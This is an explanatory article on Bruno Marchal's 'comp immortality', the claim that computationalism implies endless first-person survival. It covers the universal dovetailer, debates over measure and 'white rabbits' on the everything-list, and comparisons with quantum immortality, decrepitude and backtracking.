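# Comp immortality: the claim that computationalism implies endless first-person survival

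## What is comp immortality, and who used the term?

Comp immortality is the claim that if a person can survive having their brain replaced by a suitable digital computer, then from their own point of view they never stop having experiences. "Comp" is short for computationalism. On this view, many computations pass through the exact state a person is in now, and at least one of them always goes on to a further experience, which makes it a continuation of the person.

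Suppose a driver hits a tree at high speed and dies. Comp immortality is compatible with other people seeing the driver die. But the driver's last conscious state also has continuations in which the driver survives, perhaps in a car that stopped a metre short of the tree, or in a hospital bed with severe injuries. If comp immortality is true, the driver's next experience belongs to one of those continuations.

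The claim comes from Bruno Marchal, a Belgian researcher then at the IRIDIA laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, who had defended his doctoral thesis in France in 1998. He argued for it on the everything-list, a mailing list that Wei Dai started in 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Most writing about comp immortality is therefore in emails, many of them quick replies to other replies.

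Marchal's claim is conditional on comp, which Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, takes as a working hypothesis without arguing for or against it. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, had imagined a coin toss that splits the world in two, with him dying instantly in one branch and living normally in the other. The question was what chance of survival he should expect from his own point of view. Marchal (2005), in *Re: Quantum Immortality and Information Flow*, answered that nobody who assumes comp can defend even odds, and that survival with probability 1 is a consequence of comp.

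Papaioannou's example resembles a better-known idea, quantum immortality. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a device kills or spares the experimenter depending on the outcome of a quantum event. However often the experimenter repeats this, they survive in some branch, and nobody experiences the branches in which they are dead. Quantum immortality is the claim that, if many-worlds is true, a person always experiences a branch in which they survive, whatever the danger. Euan Squires introduced the thought experiment in 1986. Hans Moravec published it independently in 1987, as did Marchal in 1988. Marchal returned to it in 1991, and Max Tegmark gave a formal version in 1998. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantum Immortality* (2020) adds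 a premise that often goes unstated, pattern identity theory, which is roughly the view that a person continues wherever the right pattern continues. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that supporters of many-worlds still disagree about the conclusion.

### What comp assumes

Marchal set out his hypothesis for the list on 31 January 2000. In that post, Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, compressed it into one line:

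COMP = ∃n SURV-SUBST(n) + CT + AR

The first term means that there is some level of detail, n, such that I would survive if a surgeon replaced my brain with a digital device that does the same job down to that level. This substitution level might be that of neurons, molecules, or something much finer. Marchal later called this part of comp the "yes doctor" hypothesis, after the patient who agrees to the operation. He also described the patient's consent as an act of faith, because on his account nobody can know the right level and the doctor has to bet on one.

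CT is the Church-Turing thesis, named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that any procedure can compute. This implies that every universal computer can imitate every other, so the make of the replacement brain does not matter.

AR is arithmetical realism, the assumption that statements about whole numbers are true or false whether or not anyone checks them. On this view, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is already true or false, and so is any statement that a given program will eventually stop.

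Marchal thought arithmetical realism drew more criticism than it deserved. A critic who posted as 1Z repeatedly objected that comp tacitly assumed Platonism, the doctrine that numbers exist in their own right. Marchal (2006), in *Re: Numbers, Machine and Father Ted*, replied that he needed only the belief that classical logic is sound for arithmetic. The dispute resumed in September 2009, when 1Z (2009), in *Yablo, Quine and Carnap on ontology*, opened a thread with a summary of the philosophical debate over whether talk of mathematical existence is merely metaphorical. Marchal answered that he could not even state Church's thesis without assuming that arithmetical truth is independent of him. When m.a. (2009), in *Re: Yablo, Quine and Carnap on ontology*, asked for a version without acronyms, Marchal said much the same about the law of excluded middle, the rule that a statement is either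 true or false.

Marchal later dropped arithmetical realism from the definition. He told Russell Standish, an Australian physicist and long-standing member of the list, that he now defined comp as "yes doctor" plus the Church-Turing thesis (Marchal 2018), because people read too much into the arithmetical part and the Church-Turing thesis makes no sense without it anyway. The Church-Turing thesis concerns programs, some of which run forever, so it presupposes that program number 678, given the input 890, either stops or does not. He had listed the assumption separately in case a member of his thesis jury was an intuitionist, who rejects the excluded middle, or an ultrafinitist, who doubts that very large numbers exist. The shorter definition still relies on the same assumption, so a reader who thinks arithmetic is a human invention with no facts of its own has as much reason to reject the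 2018 version as the one from 2000.

Comp also goes further than what philosophers of mind usually mean by computationalism. Wei Dai raised this in 2001, quoting a glossary that defined computationalism as the notion that the formal or functional properties of a computational system can entirely explain how the mind operates. Marchal (2001), in *Re: Marchal's CC&Q paper*, accepted the point and wondered about switching to "icomp", for indexical comp. An indexical is a word like "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, and comp makes a claim about the "I" that computationalism does not. Someone can believe that minds are entirely computational and still refuse the operation because they think whoever wakes up afterwards will have a perfectly good mind and all the patient's memories, but be somebody else. Comp rules that position out because it includes a claim about personal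 survival. Comp immortality depends on this claim, since without it a computation that continues from the driver's last state is only about someone very like the driver.

Comp is more permissive about level, though, than most computational theories of mind. Marchal defined a "generalised brain" as whatever portion of the universe is needed to reproduce a person's consciousness, including their surroundings if necessary. In the 2004 paper he allowed this to be the whole Milky Way. A philosopher who thinks the mind extends into the body or the environment can therefore still accept comp, provided a computer could imitate all of it.

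### The first-person view, the dovetailer and measure

The first-person view of an event is what the person undergoing it experiences, and the third-person view is what an outside observer records. Marchal made this distinction precise with a thought experiment involving two diaries. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller and destroys the body, and a year later another machine rebuilds the traveller in Helsinki from the stored data. The observer's diary covers the year of waiting, but the traveller, who carries the other diary through the process, writes only that he left Brussels and arrived in Helsinki.

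If the second machine builds two copies, one in Washington and one in Moscow, an observer can predict exactly what will happen, but the traveller cannot predict which city he will find himself in, because each copy will write down only one city. Marchal called this first-person indeterminacy, and he thought it reasonable in a case this symmetrical to give each city a probability of one half.

Cases with more copies need a rule for weighting them. The weight that the rule gives to a set of copies, branches or computations is called the set's measure. If one copy wakes in Washington and nine wake in Moscow, Moscow seems to get nine tenths of the weight. But Marchal noticed a problem when the cities are simulations and the nine Moscow experiences are identical in every detail. No copy could tell that there are nine of them, so someone might count the nine as one and give Moscow one half again.

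An observer moment is a single momentary experience, such as seeing a camera flash. To work out what a person should expect to experience next, list members often asked how much measure each possible next observer moment has. For Marchal, an observer moment under comp is a computational state together with all the computations that run through it, so it already includes its possible futures.

The universal dovetailer supplies all those computations. It is a program that runs every possible program by doing a little of each in turn, without end. It might do one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of 1, 2 and 3, and so on. It cannot finish the first program before starting the second, because some programs never stop and no general method can pick those out in advance. Given unlimited time, the dovetailer reaches every state that any computer could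 reach, and Marchal held that it reaches each of them infinitely often. If comp is true, those states include the reader's present state.

Marchal built this apparatus for a larger purpose than immortality. Standish later explained that purpose in the thread *Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license*, which began with Standish (2023): if consciousness is computational, then the physical world we observe comes entirely from the random splitting of experience within the dovetailer's run. Marchal called this the reversal because it makes physics a branch of the psychology of machines.

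### The history of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in Marchal (1999), *Re: SSA*, posted on 13 May 1999. It replied to Jacques Mallah, who rejected the whole line of thought and had written that immortality is "observationally false". Marchal answered that Mallah was confusing the first-person and third-person views, and that "QM and comp immortality" are immortality only from a first-person perspective. He argued that neither gives you reason to expect to see a friend survive a big crash. You can expect to survive your own crash, but you still have some reason to dread it, because you will most likely continue in a world close to the one where you crashed, and you may be badly hurt there. Marchal did not define the phrase, which suggests that his readers already knew the idea, if not the name.

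The same post gives the claim as the formula COMP + HE ⇒ immortality. HE stands for the "extravagant hypothesis" that a real, physical universal dovetailer is running somewhere in our universe. Marchal thought he could do without HE and referred Mallah to chapter 4 of his thesis.

Marchal uses the hyphenated form "comp-immortality" in the post of 31 January 2000. Its main argument has fifteen steps, ends in the reversal, and does not mention immortality. He uses the term afterwards, in his comments on how to assign measure, where he remarks that weighing whole computational histories instead of single states leads quickly to comp-immortality. He thought this ironic, since he credited the suggestion to Mallah.

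By 2012 Marchal was describing quantum immortality as a product of comp immortality. Prince (2012), in *QTI and eternal torment*, had asked the list about a paper by the philosopher István Aranyosi, who argues that quantum immortality need not mean becoming ever more decrepit. On 8 June Marchal replied that he was not sure anyone should worry about quantum immortality, "which arises itself from the comp immortality". This fits the reversal, because if all of physics comes out of computations, then quantum branches do too, and surviving in one of them is a special case of having a continuation.

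The term seems to be largely Marchal's own, as the others in that thread did not adopt it. Nick Prince wrote "QTI", for the quantum theory of immortality, and a member called Pierz wrote "QI" and added that his point was about many-worlds, not comp. Brent Meeker discussed what death would amount to under comp and suggested that the closest continuation of a dying person might be the simple mental life of a lizard, but he had no special name for the idea.

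Marchal's autobiographical book, *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023), suggests why the subject mattered to him. He recalls that he first raised the question behind his work in 1963, at age eight, and says that his motivation has always been linked to a fear of death. As a small boy he made his parents promise that he would wake up the next morning. He liked fairies and angels mainly because they were immortal, and after his father told him that they did not exist, he became obsessed with how long various animals live. But the book's introduction gives the principal result of his work as "comp → reversal" and never mentions comp immortality.

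## How is it supposed to follow from comp?

Marchal argued for comp immortality in two ways. In 1999 he combined HE, the assumption that a universal dovetailer is really running somewhere, with thought experiments about copying people. In January 2000 he compared the number of computations that stop with the number that never do.

### The argument of 1999

Marchal put the formula COMP + HE ⇒ immortality to Mallah and argued for it from points Mallah had granted in an earlier thread, "valuable errors". According to Marchal, Mallah had agreed that he could survive with a digital body, and that someone who goes through a copying machine should expect to end up as one of the copies at random. He had also agreed that the copies cannot tell from the inside how long they waited or whether their surroundings are virtual. Marchal thought first-person immortality followed "quite easily" from these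 points.

Comp is the claim that a person can survive with a digital body, and not everyone on the list accepted it. In April 1999 Gilles Henri compared people to a computer whose memory chips lose their magnetisation above about 30°C. When a chip cools, each bit comes back as 0 or 1 depending on the fine physical detail of the memory cell. If the machine also drives a fan, predicting what it will do may require simulating the whole atmosphere. Henri doubted that anything without a person's molecular structure could taste a new meal or react to a new virus as that person would. Marchal's "generalised brain" answers much of this objection, since a copy can include the atmosphere if the atmosphere matters. Henri's example counts against comp only if no level of detail in the copy would be enough.

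The copying step uses the traveller from Brussels whose copies wake up in Washington and Moscow. In January 2001 Marchal explained the traveller's possible predictions to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist with his own theory of a program that generates all universes. The traveller can't be certain of either city, because of first-person indeterminacy. If he predicts that he will be nowhere, he is predicting his own death, which would mean comp is false. So he should expect to be in one of the two cities without knowing which.

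The argument for survival depends mostly on that refusal to allow "nowhere". The refusal is hard to object to here, because both machines certainly work and comp says that the traveller survives such a machine. Whether "nowhere" is still ruled out when most of the copies die is a separate dispute.

A year's delay in Moscow alone gives the traveller no reason to change his odds, because he cannot notice it, just as he could not notice the delay on the way to Helsinki. In a further variation, the scanner in Brussels leaves the original unharmed, and a machine in Amsterdam builds one copy. In his 2004 paper, Marchal treated this as another duplication, with Brussels and Amsterdam as the two destinations and no delay at Brussels. If the odds were even before, the traveller should now give even odds to finding himself in Amsterdam. Marchal admitted that this is counterintuitive, since all that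 happens in Brussels is that somebody takes a very detailed picture. But the argument depends on this conclusion, because a dovetailer does not scan or destroy anyone. People living alongside one are in the position of the unharmed original, with copies of them appearing elsewhere later.

The copies can also wake up in simulations of Washington and Moscow. A good simulation is indistinguishable from the real city for some finite time, and a more detailed one remains so for longer. Marchal concluded that the odds do not depend on when or where a copy appears, or on whether its surroundings are real.

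If HE is true, the dovetailer keeps returning to whatever state the driver from the earlier example is in, and each occurrence is like the delayed copy in a simulated Moscow. Marchal told Mallah that even if he were, by a kind of miracle, a flesh-and-blood person in a physical universe now, he should expect to belong to one of the dovetailer's virtual histories an instant later.

If comp is true, at least one of those histories goes on. The driver's last conscious state has a finite description, and some program starts from that description and simulates a car that stops a metre short of the tree. The dovetailer runs every program, so it runs that one. The same reasoning applies to the driver's next state and to each one after it, so no state is the last.

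This also shows that the driver can infer little from the existence of a continuation. The dovetailer also runs a program that starts from the same description and simulates a driver who is suddenly on the Moon, and another that feeds the driver's senses pure static. What the driver should expect depends on how much weight each kind of continuation gets, and the 1999 argument does not settle that.

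### Dropping the physical dovetailer

HE is a large assumption. A dovetailer never finishes, so it needs a universe with unlimited time and memory. Marchal called such a universe "robust" and suggested a steady-state universe or one that expands for ever. Standish (2016) points out in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that anyone can run a dovetailer on an existing computer, but it will only complete a short initial part of its work, and the universe might run down before any conscious program has started. If our universe does run down that early, and only computations that physically happen can produce experiences, then the 1999 argument fails even if comp is true.

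One of Marchal's two ways of doing without HE was Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than an explanation needs. If arithmetical realism is true, it is a fact about numbers that a certain program passes through a certain state, whether or not anyone runs it. Marchal argued in January 2000 that once these facts explain why machines are right to believe in physical laws, a physical universe is redundant, and so is a physical dovetailer. But this argument works only after someone has derived the laws of physics from computations, which Marchal had not done.

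His other way was the movie-graph argument, which he first published in French in 1988. In it, a conscious program runs on a network of artificial neurons that sit in a glass plate and signal to each other with light. A camera films the plate at work. Marchal then cuts some of the connections and projects the film back onto the plate, so that the cut-off neurons still light up at the right moments and every neuron goes through the same states as before. If he keeps cutting, the plate eventually does nothing, and he can remove it and leave only the film. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on physical activity alone then seems committed to saying that the film is conscious. Marchal found this absurd and concluded that experience belongs to the computation itself, which on his view exists in arithmetic without any machine.

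The philosopher Tim Maudlin independently reached a similar result in 1989. His machine, Olympia, replays a recording of a conscious computation. An obvious objection is that Olympia is not computing, because it would do the same thing even if its inputs had been different. So Maudlin attached an idle copy of the original computer to every step, ready to take over if anything departed from the recording. Nothing ever does, so the copies never move. If they are what makes Olympia conscious, then someone could switch its consciousness on and off by connecting and disconnecting parts that do nothing.

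The argument relies on substantial assumptions. One is that a machine that only plays back a recording is too simple to be conscious, an assumption Standish notes is unstated in Maudlin's case. Another is that the idle parts really are idle. Standish objects that they are not if many-worlds is true, since the inputs differ in other branches and the copies become active there. He does not think this preserves the physical universe as an explanation, because he counts such a multiverse as robust anyway.

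A critic who accepts the absurdity can still give up comp. By Marchal's account, Maudlin tried to modify comp to keep materialism, while Marchal kept comp and modified materialism. A critic can also accept arithmetical realism but reject the last step of the argument. Even if it is a timeless truth that some program reaches the driver's state at its ten-billionth step, perhaps nobody feels anything as a result.

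Mallah readily accepted the dovetailer. In July 1999 he wrote that if every mathematical structure exists, then all Turing machines exist and run all possible programs. He did, however, dispute how to weight them.

### Counting the futures that never stop

The 2000 argument grew out of an attempt to find those weights. Marchal started with the simplest rule, which gives equal weight to every possible next state. A brain with n inputs, each either on or off, has 2ⁿ possible next states, and the dovetailer produces all of them. Nearly all of them are patternless, so a person who weighted them equally should expect every experiment to look like television static. Our experience isn't like that, so Marchal decided that the weight must go to whole computational histories instead.

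Marchal then asked how long a history is, and chose the easiest answer, which is to include all of its steps. Some computations that pass through a person's present state eventually stop, and others never do. At most ℵ₀ (aleph-nought) of them stop, which is as many as there are whole numbers, so these could be put in a numbered list. Marchal held that at least 2^ℵ₀ never stop, which is as many as there are real numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can include all of those. Marchal inferred that the computations that stop do not affect the probabilities at all, and called the result "immortality with a revenge".

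If this worked, it would do more than the 1999 argument, because it should persuade even someone who thinks death is a possible outcome like any other. In the 1999 argument, Marchal appealed to comp to rule out "nowhere" in the copying case. Here his calculation includes the futures that come to an end, and he tries to show that their probability is zero.

Schmidhuber objected that a dovetailer cannot generate uncountably many things, because its outputs and steps are countable. Marchal replied with the example of a program that writes 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, then all the strings of three digits, and so on forever. No stage contains an infinite string, but longer and longer beginnings of every infinite string keep appearing. A dovetailer can feed these growing strings to other programs as input. At any point, an outside observer has seen only finitely many finite pieces, but a person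 inside one of the programs cannot notice the wait between one piece and the next. Marchal therefore held that all the infinite histories matter from the first-person view, even though the dovetailer never completes any of them.

### Mallah's reply and the white rabbits

Marchal had posted a first version of the count on 24 January 2000. On 3 February Mallah replied "Bullshit" and argued that Marchal could get such numbers only by relying on infinitely long programs, and that he would then have lots of white rabbits.

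A finite program with no endless input is a finite string of symbols, and one can list all such strings. So only ℵ₀ of these programs never stop, and they do not outnumber the ones that do. To reach 2^ℵ₀, Marchal has to include programs that read an endless stream of input, and a finite program together with an endless stream amounts to an infinitely long program.

On the list, a "white rabbit" is a lawless, bizarre experience that a theory wrongly predicts to be common. In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish traces the problem to the philosopher John Leslie, who called it the failure of induction. Standish supposes that the name "white rabbit" comes from Lewis Carroll. If every possible universe exists, there seem to be far more ways for a universe to become lawless than to stay orderly, so we should expect ours to become lawless at any moment. Endless input makes this worse, because a typical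 endless stream is random. If it reaches the driver through the eyes and ears, the driver sees static. So most of the streams that give Marchal his enormous majority of endless futures are nonsense.

Mallah preferred to make the weight proportional to the number of copies. He took the number of copies of a program of length l to be proportional to 1/2^l, because a shorter program leaves more room for junk code. Among strings of 100 bits, a program that occupies the first 10 bits can be followed by anything in the remaining 90, so 2⁹⁰ strings contain it. A program of 20 bits has only 2⁸⁰ such strings, about a thousandth as many. Orderly worlds have short programs and so get most of the weight. Standish uses a similar weighting, with the example of air molecules coming together as a fire-breathing dragon. Describing that requires specifying some 10³⁰ molecules, whereas the big bang and the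 laws of physics take very little space to describe. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, universes with short algorithms are also immensely more likely than others, on a mild assumption about how the universes come about.

Members of the list saw problems with this solution too. A bizarre world whose program is 50 bits longer than an orderly world's gets only 1/2⁵⁰ of the orderly world's weight, but there could be a great many bizarre worlds. In the thread *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, one member worked out that the rabbits stay rare only if there are too few bizarre worlds to cancel this penalty, and said that trying to check this led into a "quagmire". Another critic, whose words appear in *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, suspected that people chose the weighting because it gives the answer they want. The critic thought that if the universe were obviously complicated, the same people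 would be writing papers about how natural it is to favor complexity.

Marchal objected that the 1/2^l weighting directly determines a person's future only if the person's generalised brain is the entire universe. In that case, the weight of the universe's program is also the weight of the person's history. If the generalised brain is smaller, the same brain state occurs in many different programs, and their weights have to be combined.

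But in January 2007 Marchal told Papaioannou that the dovetailer runs every program on every stream, and that it therefore "seems" impossible to avoid white noise and flying pigs. If too many of these white rabbits remained after a proper analysis, comp would be false. In quantum mechanics, contributions from different histories can cancel out. Marchal hoped something similar would make most of the rabbits vanish, however numerous they were, but nobody had done the calculation.

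### Infinitely many futures can still be improbable

The size of an infinite set does not determine its probability, which is a more basic problem for the counting argument than the rabbits. In an example that comes from neither Marchal nor Mallah, a program reads two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It stops unless both are 0, in which case it goes on reading random bits forever. The program has three finite histories (01, 10 and 11) and uncountably many infinite ones, because any endless string of bits can follow 00. By Marchal's reasoning the finite histories should be negligible, but the program stops with probability 3/4.

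A computation that stops after reading l random bits keeps a probability of 1/2^l, however many infinite computations there are. A universal computer that takes its whole program from random bits also has a chance of stopping, called Chaitin's Ω, which is strictly between 0 and 1. In his post of 31 January, Marchal remarks that an extra line of code would make any dovetailer compute Ω, in a sense.

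Marchal could object to the figure of 3/4, because he was inclined to count indistinguishable copies as one, and the infinite strings that begin with 01 all give this program the same short history. If each history counts once, the random bits no longer fix the odds, and neither does anything else. One can consistently give the three finite histories any total weight from 0 to 1 and divide the rest among the infinite ones. Marchal needs a further rule to make the total for the finite histories 0.

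Even with such a rule, the argument would have a gap, because a computation can run forever without containing an observer. One example is a program that prints the digits of pi without end. A simulation could also pass through the driver's last conscious state, simulate the driver's death, and then compute the weather over the empty field forever. Marchal's count would include this simulation among the endless futures, even though the driver is dead in it.

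### The missing probability rule

Marchal acknowledged that he had no rule. Later in the same post he sketched a formula for the probability of waking up in Washington. It combines the endless computations that pass through the traveller's present state with a weighting that favours short programs. He wrote "::" for the relation between the two, but admitted that "personally I have never been able to define it", and he described almost the whole discussion on the list as a search for it. Part of the difficulty was that memory loss might let separate histories merge. A year later he told Schmidhuber that he was "a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if there was one.

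He turned instead to provability logic, which studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. There he counts a statement as certain when it holds in all of a machine's continuations and the machine has at least one. Without the second condition, every statement would count as certain for a machine with no continuations. But this definition already requires a continuation, so it cannot be used to show that the machine will have one. The approach also describes only what has probability 1, so it does not give a traveller the odds of ending up in Moscow.

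Others have proposed actual rules for assigning measure. Standish gives each program of length l a weight of 1/2^l and sums the weights of all programs that end up carrying out a given computation. The total over all observer moments is infinite, but he argues that the ratio between one moment's measure and the next's is still well defined. He restricts the measure to conscious programs, so the chance of survival depends on whether a program that has just stopped still counts as conscious. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) stays closer to Mallah's idea of counting copies. It defines a computation's measure as the largest number of independent implementations it has, so a bigger machine running one computation does not automatically count as many implementations.

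The physicist Markus Müller has developed the most complete rule for what an observer will see next. His theory is separate from Marchal's but starts from the same question. His *Law without law* (2017) represents an observer as a finite string of bits that contains all their memories and current observations. The more simply a string can be described given the present one, the more likely it is to come next. Copies do not affect these probabilities, so even if the universe contains 10⁹⁰ random fluctuations that exactly match someone's brain, that person need not expect to continue as one of them. According to *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), because the probabilities depend only on the observer's own state, switching off a simulation does not in general end its inhabitants' experience from their own point of view.

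Müller illustrates what he calls subjective immortality with a meteorite. From Alice's point of view, it has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Bob. From Bob's point of view, something else happens, because Müller's postulates require every observer to pass into another state. Bob's survival is therefore assumed in the postulates rather than derived from the probability rule. Müller suspects that Bob keeps his memories only because the version of the postulates he uses cannot represent forgetting.

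## How does it differ from quantum immortality?

The two claims differ mainly in where a person's next experience comes from. In many-worlds, the universe has one quantum state, and the driver's possible futures are the branches that arise from the crash. Under comp, the driver's possible futures are all the computations that pass through the driver's present state, whatever kind of world they simulate.

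| | Quantum immortality | Comp immortality |
|---|---|---|
| What supplies the futures | Branches of one quantum state | All computations through the person's present state |
| What one must assume | Many-worlds, and a view of identity on which the survivor in a branch is the same person | Survival with a digital brain at some level of detail, and the Church-Turing thesis |
| Which futures count | Those that physics allows from the present situation | Any that continue the person's state, including simulations and worlds with other laws |
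| Which is more basic, according to Marchal | It follows from comp immortality | It gives rise to quantum immortality |

Comp already includes a claim about personal survival, while quantum immortality needs a separate premise about identity. The philosopher David Papineau, who supports many-worlds but rejects quantum immortality, argues that a survivor of quantum suicide learns "I survived", not just that somebody survived, and that many-worlds makes this no more likely than any other theory does. O'Brien replies that if there are no facts about a person beyond the physical and psychological ones, "I" can only refer to the survivor afterwards, so the survivor learns nothing further. This is much like Marchal's refusal to let the traveller predict "nowhere". But O'Brien considers only deaths that come without warning, such as a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light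 and destroys everything it reaches, while comp immortality is supposed to cover slow deaths too.

Comp also provides a future in situations where physics might not. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. An alien ship might rescue her, a black hole moving at nearly the speed of light might carry the Sun away, or, most likely, she might wake up and find that it was a dream. These outcomes require a universe varied enough to contain them. Under comp, her survival doesn't depend on how varied the universe is, because some program starts from her exact state and simulates her waking up.

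The difference would disappear if many-worlds contained every computation. In a comment under his blog post *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, Standish says that it can, because every solution of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is realised. He was answering a reader, Telmo Menezes, who doubted that many-worlds yields the same set of human experiences as the dovetailer. Menezes had reason to doubt this, because many-worlds as usually stated includes only one solution, the actual state of the universe, and adding the others takes a further assumption.

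In Prince's 2012 thread, Marchal wrote that quantum immortality arises from comp immortality, and that he would worry more if quantum mechanics were true and comp false. He didn't explain why, but he had just suggested that memory loss might offer a dying person a way out, and comp provides many more futures of that kind than physics alone seems to. He also warned that comp leaves too many problems open for anyone to settle the matter quickly.

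Neither kind of immortality helps those left behind, who still see the person die. Turchin gives the example of a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment and enters a lottery that kills her unless she wins. If she has a one in ten chance of winning, the child has neither the treatment nor a mother in nine tenths of the worlds. Turchin also regards quantum immortality as one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because the person should expect to survive with serious injuries.

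### The slide into decrepitude

In 1999 Marchal expected the victim of a crash to survive in the "most normal near world", and he suggested measuring nearness as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker does. Stalnaker analysed statements like "if the brakes had worked, the driver would have lived" by asking what happens in the possible world most like ours where the brakes worked. By that standard, a world where the driver survives with a broken spine may well be nearer than one where the tree vanishes.

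One such escape might be tolerable, but an immortal would go through them without end. Each is more likely to leave the person injured than unharmed, and the injuries add up. Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, credits the philosopher David Lewis with the "terrifying corollary" that we should expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state that barely sustains life.

Aranyosi thinks Lewis put the important branching too late. As Turchin reports the argument, a person needs consciousness to go on having experiences, and people normally lose consciousness before they die. In Lewis's account, the driver's future branches just before death, so the driver keeps ending up barely alive. If it instead branches just before the driver blacks out, those outcomes are excluded, and the driver should expect to avoid serious injury, for instance by not being hit too hard.

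Prince explained this to the list with a tree of possible states. A conscious person can stay conscious or become unconscious, and an unconscious person can stay that way, wake up or die. An observer may see any of these, but the person's own view includes only the conscious states. Prince doubted that this solved the problem, because severe injury is a common cause of unconsciousness. Pierz asked why a coma should be different from deep sleep, since nobody miraculously avoids falling asleep each night.

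As Pierz's question suggests, if a person's future never includes unconsciousness, then nobody should expect to sleep or have an anaesthetic. To allow for those, Aranyosi has to count someone who wakes up as the same person who fell asleep. But then a patient who wakes from a coma with brain damage also counts, so Aranyosi can't rule out all of the decrepitude.

Aranyosi, whom Turchin quotes, also argues that the more damaged a brain is, the less it can suffer, and that people who emerge from a coma tend to have amnesia. Aranyosi concludes that the worst to expect in the long run is one very brief moment of possibly painful awareness. Turchin objects that cancer, depression and total paralysis can leave consciousness intact for years, so someone could remain fully aware and in pain. But he does not expect such a state to last for millennia, because once ordinary survival becomes improbable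 enough, stranger kinds of survival become the more likely ones, such as waking up in a simulation or being revived by a future superintelligence.

### Ordinary odds up to the brink

Pierz had a second objection. Nobody can tell in advance which branches are dead ends, and some version of you is in any branch that contains a living person. Your experience should therefore follow ordinary statistics up to the brink of death. After that it would have to depart from them further and further as you barely avoid one death after another, which reminded Pierz of Zeno's paradox. Just as Einstein assumed that the laws of physics look the same at any speed, Pierz wanted the usual odds to apply at every point of experience, even at death. Pierz was happy to conclude that experience somehow continues through death, and thought that anyone who rejected this needed another solution.

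The first part of the objection counts against Aranyosi. Some version of the driver does live through the seconds before the fatal crash, and those seconds are still part of the driver's experience even if that version experiences nothing afterward.

The second part is weaker. Suppose that a disease kills 90 patients in 100, disables nine and leaves one healthy. If quantum immortality is true, a patient should expect disability with a probability of nine tenths. Disability is still nine times as likely as recovery, as in the hospital's records, because the calculation leaves out only the deaths. The same rule applies throughout life, but it makes almost no difference to a healthy person, who has little chance of dying in the next minute. So the odds can come to differ from the hospital's figures without any change in the rule. A believer still has to justify leaving out the deaths, which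 is a dispute about measure.

### Backtracking

Marchal's alternative to barely surviving was backtracking, which means surviving as a version of yourself who never met the fatal event and does not remember it. He gave the example of someone who decides to die by atomic bomb to make survival as unlikely as possible. A quantum fluke might still let the person survive the explosion, but the chance is minute. Marchal suggested that the person might be more likely to continue in a world where they never decided to use the bomb.

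He credited the idea to Saibal Mitra, a member of the list, though he had not read Mitra's paper on the subject. In *Changing the past by forgetting*, Mitra (2009) considers disasters instead of death. A machine backs up its memory every day and restores the last backup whenever it learns that a disaster is coming. It also occasionally restores the backup at random, when it has heard of no disaster. Afterwards it cannot tell whether it had learned of a disaster, because its memory is the same either way.

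Let p be the machine's chance of learning of a disaster at a given moment, and q the fraction of disaster-free cases in which it resets anyway. When the machine looks around again after a reset, the chance that it finds a disaster coming is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, a machine that was certain to face an asteroid can forget about it and then have only about a one in 10,000 chance of facing it.

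Mitra acknowledges that the same formula holds in a world without branches. There the asteroid is either coming or not, and the probability of one in 10,000 only measures the machine's ignorance. Mitra argues that in many-worlds the reset machine has the same conscious state in both kinds of branch, so it is not yet determined which kind it will find itself in. This requires that the coming disaster leave no trace in the machine's conscious state at the time of the backup. Mitra thinks it unreasonable to insist that there is always such a trace, even if the disaster has already affected the exact positions of the machine's atoms.

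Forgetting does not reduce the number of disasters. The chance of resetting and then finding a disaster is still p, so outside observers see just as many machines destroyed. The machine gains something only if it should identify with every machine in the same state, including those that no asteroid threatened. Mitra accepts that the machine could never verify that it had switched branches. He also extends the idea to people, arguing that there is no benefit in testing for a disaster you can do nothing about, because learning of it keeps you in the branch where it happens.

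Mitra's machine survives its reset and has a backup to restore, but Marchal's bomb destroys the brain with the memory of the decision still in it, so that memory must be removed first. Quantum mechanics alone offers no obvious way to do this. Comp does, because some program starts from the person's last state, deletes the memory of the decision and ends in the state of someone who never made it. Marchal thought that such amnesia might cause computations to fuse from the person's own point of view.

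Marchal said that whether this is likely depends on comparing the measure of all the histories, including those with partial amnesia, and he had no rule for doing that. In another thread, "QTI & euthanasia", a member asked about a person who has two copies, one exact and one with roughly half the memories. Marchal replied that a prediction about the future requires remembering the relevant past. He compared the question to asking for the chance of a six when you know you will forget having thrown the dice, and he was not sure that it made sense. If it doesn't, the claim that backtracking is more probable than surviving the explosion doesn't make sense either.

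He nonetheless called backtracking "highly plausible" in Prince's thread, citing reports of momentary amnesia in dreams and under drugs. Those reports come from people whose brains kept working, and they show only that memories can disappear, which was not in dispute. When Prince asked whether anyone could be aware of having backtracked, Marchal answered "Not in normal circumstances".

### Is the survivor still you?

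Brent Meeker pointed out that backtracking has no obvious limit. A man who dies of a heart attack might backtrack to the cheeseburger he ate in 1965. Meeker thought gaps in memory that large show that comp leaves no well-defined "you". If people can be copied and fork, "you" is at best a working approximation.

He had already questioned whether comp rules out death at all. A great many computations are not you, so all the ones that are you could at some point stop being you, and that would be your death. The lizard was his alternative, in case those computations approached some very simple state instead. You could call that survival, but which lizard you became would be rather arbitrary.

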